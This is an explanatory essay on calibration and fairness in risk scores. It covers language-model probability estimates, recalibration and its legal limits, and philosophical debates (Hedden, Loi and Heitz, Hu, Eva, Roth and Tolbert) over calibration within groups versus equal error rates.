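A general language model can produce a risk score without training on the outcome. The user describes a person in words and asks for the probability that, for example, the person earns more than $50,000. In 2024 Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models this way on American census data. Scores taken from the probabilities that the models assigned to multiple-choice answers ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Models trained only to continue text gave probabilities that were not extreme enough, while models further trained to follow instructions gave probabilities that were too extreme. Asking the instruction-following models to state a number improved their calibration considerably.

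Those models are long out of date, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current ones. Platt scaling can correct both kinds of error if the developer has outcomes to fit it to. A single curve for all groups would leave any differences between them in place. Correcting those differences would require outcomes from every group, which would remove much of the convenience of a score that needs no training data.

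Hansen and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence scores for their answers. The groups in that work were kinds of question and answer, so the results aren't evidence about fairness between groups of people. The detector of abusive comments is more relevant to fairness, because its groups were comments that mention, for example, Muslims or Black people. If the detector underestimates abuse in such comments, more of that abuse stays online.

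### Reflexive recalibration

A correction makes predictions match the recorded outcomes, whatever caused them to differ. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a score before finding out why it is wrong. They cite three studies in which researchers recalibrated the Framingham heart disease score for other populations, including Japanese American men and Indigenous Australians, without asking why it had misjudged their risk.

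They imagine a score that predicts whether cancer will return. It was developed at hospital A and is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If hospital B's practice is unusual, a score recalibrated for hospital B will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's practice, the recalibrated score will soon be wrong at hospital B too. A hospital that knew the cause of the miscalibration could choose the version that suits its own pathologists.

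Knowing the cause can also make a local study unnecessary. A family history of prostate cancer predicts more risk in ordinary clinical records than in research data, because researchers record every affected relative while doctors tend to note only the striking cases. That finding applies to any hospital where doctors record family history this way. Recalibrating at each site would also be impractical, because about 5,000 American hospitals have intensive care units, many of which have fewer than five beds.

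The objection is even stronger when the records cause the miscalibration, as they can when health costs stand in for illness or arrests for offences. Recalibration would then improve the audit results, but the score would still be an inaccurate measure of need or offending.

But patients need treatment before the investigation ends. If the outcome data are reliable and conditions are stable, the corrected probability is the better guide for now, even if nobody knows why the original was wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the cause, and they think even a partial explanation is useful. Kapash and colleagues' results suggest that corrections can still work after some changes in population, but the results don't cover a change in how doctors record the data.

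### Group membership and the law

Swaminathan and colleagues also point out that changing a score's constant for one ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for ethnicity. Recalibrating by race therefore makes race an input to the score, even if the original model did not include it.

Whether scores may be corrected separately for each group depends on the country and the decision. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which appears to rule out separate recalibration of such tests. Courts have been more willing to accept the use of sex in criminal justice scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed the use of COMPAS scores that took sex into account because doing so made them more accurate. In medicine, PREVENT leaves out race,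 while the British QRISK3 and QR4 scores for cardiovascular disease include ethnicity, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*. The developers of the British scores checked calibration in subgroups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that multicalibration may avoid part of the legal problem, since it covers every group a simple rule can identify and doesn't single out groups defined by race or sex. They also give an example in which ignoring ancestry would be absurd. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so a genetics company has to predict it accurately inside and outside that group, even if this produces more false positives among Ashkenazi customers.

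A developer who may not use race or sex can still run the algorithm on the permitted facts. This corrects differences between groups only as far as those facts account for them. For example, if one group's higher risk comes from kidney disease, a measure of kidney function can replace the group label. In the table of 4,000 people, only race and sex are known, so no lawful correction would be possible if the law excluded both. An auditor would need records of race and sex even to discover the error.

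## Moral arguments: is calibration within groups necessary or sufficient for fairness?

Correcting a score group by group takes data and sometimes a change in the law. Whether it is worth doing depends partly on two moral questions. The first is whether a score that is miscalibrated within some group is always unfair, and philosophers and lawyers still disagree about that. The second is whether a score that is calibrated within every group can still be unfair, and the answer is fairly clearly yes.

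### Why a score should mean the same for everyone

The main argument that calibration within groups is necessary starts from the dilemma that Kleinberg and colleagues described. If a score of 0.2 corresponds to a default rate of 10% among women and 30% among men, a bank that refuses anyone whose risk is above 15% must either turn away women whose risk is only 10% or take the applicant's sex into account.

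Elzayn and Goldin add that decisions based on such a score are less justified for one group than for the other, and that this is a matter of degree. A gap of 20 percentage points between women and men with the same score is worse than a gap of one point.

In the version of the argument in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), a given score should be equally good evidence about a person whichever group they belong to. If it isn't, relying on it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group, which is only one kind of unfairness. An employer who rejects somebody for poor eye contact, for example, may be unfair to that person, but not because of their group, unless eye contact is related to group membership.

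Hedden notes that fairness in this sense may require less than full calibration. If a score of 0.2 corresponds to a real risk of 30% in every group, it is inaccurate but means the same in each of them. COMPAS scores, which aren't probabilities, can meet only this weaker condition.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's best-known argument is against the other statistical criteria. A single predictor that is perfectly fair but violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

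In one thought experiment, each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B, also at random. A predictor uses the number on each person's label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The predictor ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do better. It is hard to see how its predictions could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

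Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, but all the other figures differ.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
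| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads among people predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails among people predicted tails | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
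| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is a criterion proposed or discussed as a test of fairness, and the predictor fails all ten. It fails because the coins in room A have probabilities of heads far from 0.5, which makes their flips easy to predict, while those in room B have probabilities close to 0.5. Unequal base rates, which the impossibility theorems require, can't be the cause.

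The predictor satisfies calibration within groups, but this was almost guaranteed because every score is the true chance. The example therefore gives no positive reason to think calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden acknowledges this and relies on the argument about evidence instead, concluding only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary.

### Replies to the coin example

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They accept that the argument is valid but deny that it applies to most machine learning. One can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, whereas a model predicts what a person will do from data about other people. Fairness criteria that are unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for such predictions.

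Hedden partly answers this reply with a second version of the example. It starts with any predictor of reoffending or default that gets each person's probability right, wherever its data came from. The people it scores are assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates in the rooms may differ, but the predictor still treats no one unfairly on account of their room.

However, if the forty coins in the example are assigned to rooms at random, the chance that exactly those twenty end up in room A is about one in 138 billion. In large random groups the error rates would be nearly equal, so a big gap would suggest that something other than chance had sorted the people. Race and sex, unlike rooms, affect people's lives and the facts that a model uses. Hedden accepts all this and allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, since the example shows only that they are not unfair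 in themselves.

A defender of the other criteria could also restrict them to groups that matter socially, which would exclude the rooms because people are not oppressed for being in one room or the other. But the defender would have to explain why unequal error rates are unfair between races when the same rates, produced in the same way, are fair between rooms.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to giving calibration special status, because whether a score means the same for each group bears on what one should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what one does. Hedden replies that beliefs can wrong people too. For example, in 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Her belief that he was an attendant seems objectionable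 even apart from what she did.

### When miscalibration is discrimination

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They adopt a definition of discrimination by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, discriminating against someone means treating them worse than others because they belong to a socially important group, when such treatment leaves the group worse off or comes from hostility or a belief that its members are inferior.

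Their first example is a film recommender that gives each user the probability that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film the user likes is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If p is the true probability, watching is worth 2p − 1 on average, so it makes sense to watch when p is above 0.5. Ann, a user whose scores are calibrated, gains 0.25 per recommendation on average if the films' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

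The recommender is miscalibrated for men, so Bob's scores are wrong. If his scores are 0.2 too high, he also watches films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21. The miscalibration then makes men worse off than women, so it counts as discrimination under the definition.

Equal error rates would not prevent this. Suppose men and women each watch the same number of films that they should have skipped, but the men had a 10% chance of enjoying each of theirs and the women a 40% chance. A man loses 0.8 on average by watching such a film, and a woman loses 0.2. But miscalibration that never moves a score across 0.5 leaves Bob no worse off. Loi and Heitz reply that users have different alternatives for the evening and therefore different thresholds, so almost any miscalibration will leave some of them worse off.

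In Loi and Heitz's second example, a judge keeps prisoners whom a tool labels "high risk" and releases the rest. The tool's developers used a different threshold for each sex so that the labels would have equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women. Since the base rates differ, the labels can't also mean the same risk for both. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended. Among all those who would not have reoffended, the average harm is the same for men and women, so on their account neither group is worse off and there is no discrimination.

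This result depends on which people the average includes. If 20% of the women and 50% of the men would reoffend, a false positive rate of 20% in both groups means that the judge wrongly detains 16% of all the women but only 10% of all the men. Loi and Heitz also consider averaging the harm over all members of each group, and prove that equalising this average doesn't require calibrated labels either.

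A different objection, and a harder one to answer, is that separate thresholds treat people with the same risk differently. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 for women and 0.5 for men. A woman with a risk of 0.4 stays in prison, while a man with the same risk goes home. She has a complaint even if women as a group are no worse off. The underlying scores in this version may also be perfectly calibrated, since the different thresholds make the labels miscalibrated. Someone who thinks calibration is a duty of the predictor, not the judge, can therefore accept the example.

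In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions the requirement more generally. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Not everyone will share that intuition. If the women a firm hires regularly do better than the men, one may suspect that the firm held the women to a higher standard.

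### Errors that cancel out

Benjamin Eva, who proposed base rate tracking as an alternative to calibration, gives a counterexample involving car insurance. In it, an algorithm scores drivers only by their credit record. The four groups in the table are the same size.

| Credit record | Score | Real risk, young drivers | Real risk, old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

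Old drivers are safer than young ones at a score of 5% and more dangerous at 10%, so the score is miscalibrated by age. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%. Eva concludes that the algorithm doesn't systematically favour either group and is fair.

Hu (2024) doubts this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver, and it is little consolation to the old driver that other old drivers' scores understate their risk. Young drivers also have a complaint, because those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit, even though credit records don't predict young drivers' risk. How one judges the case depends on whether fairness is owed to age groups as a whole or to each driver.

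### The reference class problem

Hu argues mainly against the idea that calibration within groups makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. The *reference class problem* is the old puzzle of which frequency gives the individual's own probability.

In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20. She and everyone else have a score of 8, which corresponds to a risk of 80%. The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together, but not by sex, because 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women have the outcome.

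| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

A judge can infer from calibration by race that Emily's score means the same as a Black defendant's only if race is the right group to consider for her and for everyone else. In that case, learning that Emily is a woman or has a disability should not change the estimate, but it very likely would. If the judge somehow knew the right group for each person, they could look up how often the outcome occurs in that group and wouldn't need a calibrated score.

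A weaker claim is that a woman and a man drawn at random from those with the same score have the same expected risk. Hu thinks this offers little reassurance to any actual person. One could also argue, as Hedden does, that calibration prevents people from being treated unfairly because of their group. Hu objects that a model combines many facts about a person, and that a statistic about a group can't show that someone got a wrong score because they belong to it.

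Hu's claim that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group is overstated. It is true if the groups can depend on the outcome itself, such as everyone whose coin landed tails, but nobody could pick out that group before the toss. If groups are defined by recorded facts, a score equal to each person's true risk given those facts is calibrated in every group, even if it often fails to predict the outcome. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) similarly notes that this ideal score is the only one that is trustworthy for every individual.

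The argument also weakens calibration more as a guarantee of fairness than as a way to detect problems. We learn little about Emily from the fact that a score is calibrated by race. But if a judge learns that a score of 8 means a 92.5% risk for men and a 67.5% risk for women, some people with that score must have different risks, so the judge has a reason to look further. Hu allows that calibration might still be useful as a diagnostic.

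Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, offer a partial solution to the problem behind Hu's paper, though they don't discuss the paper itself. They agree that the problem can't be solved for a single person. In one of their examples, 99% of the crowd at a rodeo got in without paying, but only one in ten of the former boy scouts and one in three of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there, so there is nobody else like him from whom to calculate a frequency.

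Roth and Tolbert show, however, that large disagreements can't last between models that score thousands of people. Suppose one hospital model predicts an average readmission rate of 30% for a group of 1,000 patients, and another predicts 10% for the same group. Whatever the real rate is, at least one model must be wrong by ten points or more. The hospital can check which one is wrong and correct it, which improves that model's Brier score. Repeating this brings the two models' predictions close together for nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that 34,000 cases are enough to bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people.

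When the outcome is rare, a tolerance of five percentage points is far too coarse. Scores of 0.1% and 5% would count as agreeing, although one is fifty times the other. A tolerance of half a point could require about 3,000 times as much data. Two models can also agree because both leave out the same useful fact.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a problem, because different prediction methods use different facts and so give different probabilities. On this view, 80% and 67.5% are not rival estimates of one true probability for Emily. But a judge still has to choose a method, and a defendant can ask whether that choice was fair.

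### A calibrated score that refuses everybody

A calibrated score can be unfair because it ignores relevant information. Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply for loans, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 0.15. Half the applicants have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.3, and a fact on the application form, such as how long they have held their job, separates the two halves. If the lender ignores that fact, everyone gets a score of 0.2. Since 200 of the 1,000 would default, the score is perfectly calibrated. But the lender refuses everyone, including the 500 people whose risk of 0.1 is below its cutoff.

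If the lender does use the fact for a second group with exactly the same risks, the score is calibrated for that group too, but half of its applicants get loans. A lender who wanted to keep out the first group could do so this way and pass any audit of calibration by group.

It would cost the lender money. A threshold of 0.15 implies that a default loses 5.7 times as much as a repaid loan earns. Lending to the 500 safer applicants would bring in 450 repaid loans and 50 defaults, for a net gain worth about 167 repaid loans. A lender might give that up out of prejudice, or might not have noticed the opportunity because the group is small.

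### What else fairness might require

A further condition might be that a predictor should use the information available. The predictor that reads the coins' labels meets this condition, but the lender does not. Multicalibration enforces part of it, since a score of 0.2 is wrong for both halves of the group and an auditor who checks people by length of employment will find the error. The auditor can't make this check if the form never asks about employment.

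A full condition would therefore have to say how much effort to put into gathering facts. Roth and Tolbert point out that all the club's attendants wore uniforms, so the woman in John Hope Franklin's case could have gotten better evidence just by looking at his clothes. The lender would profit from asking about employment as long as asking cost less per applicant than a sixth of what a repaid loan earns. If it cost more, someone would have to argue that the lender has a duty to applicants to ask anyway, for instance because 450 people who would repay can't otherwise get a loan.

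The available information may also include the group itself. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins, where every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. If the rooms have equally many coins, a predictor that ignores the room can do no better than assign each coin a 20% chance, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. So a rule against using group membership can conflict with calibration within groups, and Hedden would rather give up the rule. Hellman likewise complains that developers make algorithms less fair and less accurate than they could be because they assume the law never lets them use race.

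Another proposed condition for fairness is equal accuracy. Petersen and colleagues hold that a fair risk score should be about equally informative for every group, so they require similar discrimination as well as similar calibration. The lender's score, which has an AUC of 0.5 in the first group, would fail this condition. But so would the predictor in the coin example, which has an AUC of 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B. Nobody could raise the AUC in room B, so the only way to make the two equal would be to predict worse in room A.

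Lazar and Stone avoid this difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. The lender fails this test if the first group is disadvantaged, and the coin predictor passes. Applying the test requires judging what harm is unreasonable and how much better a model could be.

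Neither condition helps if the score predicts the wrong thing, such as health costs instead of illness or arrests instead of offences. A fair score also needs a target that measures the same thing in each group and is a good reason for the decision.

### The case for equal error rates

Supporters of error-rate balance begin with the people wronged by a prediction. In Broward County, these were defendants who had a medium or high COMPAS score but no new arrest, and this error was about twice as common for Black defendants as for white ones. Elzayn and Goldin call the principle horizontal equity, which means that people who are alike in the relevant respect should get the same treatment. Here, the relevant respect is what they went on to do.

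Hellman looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. If a court jails many harmless people in one group to avoid releasing a few dangerous ones, and does the opposite in another group, it seems to care less about wrongly jailing members of the first. In the Broward data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but only about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view from Babic and Johnson King, who think fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group and who treat unequal ratios between the error rates as initial evidence of unequal care.

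The main reply is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group. In the coin example, a threshold of 0.5 weights both kinds of error equally for everybody, yet the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. The threshold shows how the decision-maker weighs the errors, but the ratio also depends on how many people have risks far from the threshold.

A group's error rates can improve even when its treatment gets worse. Suppose that 300 defendants from one group would not reoffend and a court detains 100 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. The police then arrest 300 more members of the group for trivial offences. None of them would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 17%, although the same 100 people are in jail and 300 others were needlessly arrested.

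Error rates can, however, be evidence of unfairness that calibration misses. The lender refuses every applicant in the first group who would have repaid, but only 44% of such applicants in the second. Since the two groups have the same mix of risks, the gap can only come from how the lender treats them. If the lender ignored the employment record in both groups, the gap would disappear, but the lender would refuse 500 more applicants who would have repaid. Equal error rates are therefore not sufficient for fairness either.

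In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition than calibration, which they call Spanning. They show that it is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Whether Spanning preserves what is morally important about calibration depends on why calibration matters morally.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

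Some of the dispute is about facts. If Black defendants have more false positives, the cause may be a different distribution of risk, a model that leaves out something useful, or arrests that record offences unequally. Researchers can test the second explanation by adding information to the model and seeing whether the gap shrinks. They can also study whether judges would start to take race into account if they learned that a score was miscalibrated, and whether a government could reduce inequality more effectively by other means. Hedden argues that it is often better to leave a fair predictor alone and change taxes or the criminal justice system, but admits that such reforms may be politically impossible.

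Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. "Treat like cases alike" can mean that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, or that people who go on to behave the same way should. A judge can act only on the first reading, because nobody knows at the time who will reoffend. But someone who spends months in jail and would not have reoffended may still consider that unfair. Sometimes people want to ignore risk altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, which scan everyone's bags although some travellers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon.

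Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as a lender's profits. He would instead judge automated decisions by how they affect people's welfare, both between groups and within them. By that standard, a perfectly accurate credit score could still be objectionable if it left a poor group poorer.

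Some of these writers are also answering different questions. Hedden asks whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, Eva asks about fairness to groups, and Loi and Heitz ask whether a practice is discrimination. Their practical advice may differ less than their theories. A court that wanted to equalise error rates could keep its calibrated scores and set a different threshold for each group. Hedden mentions this as one way to respond to injustice without altering a fair predictor. The remaining question is whether a defendant should go to jail at a risk level at which someone from another group would go free.
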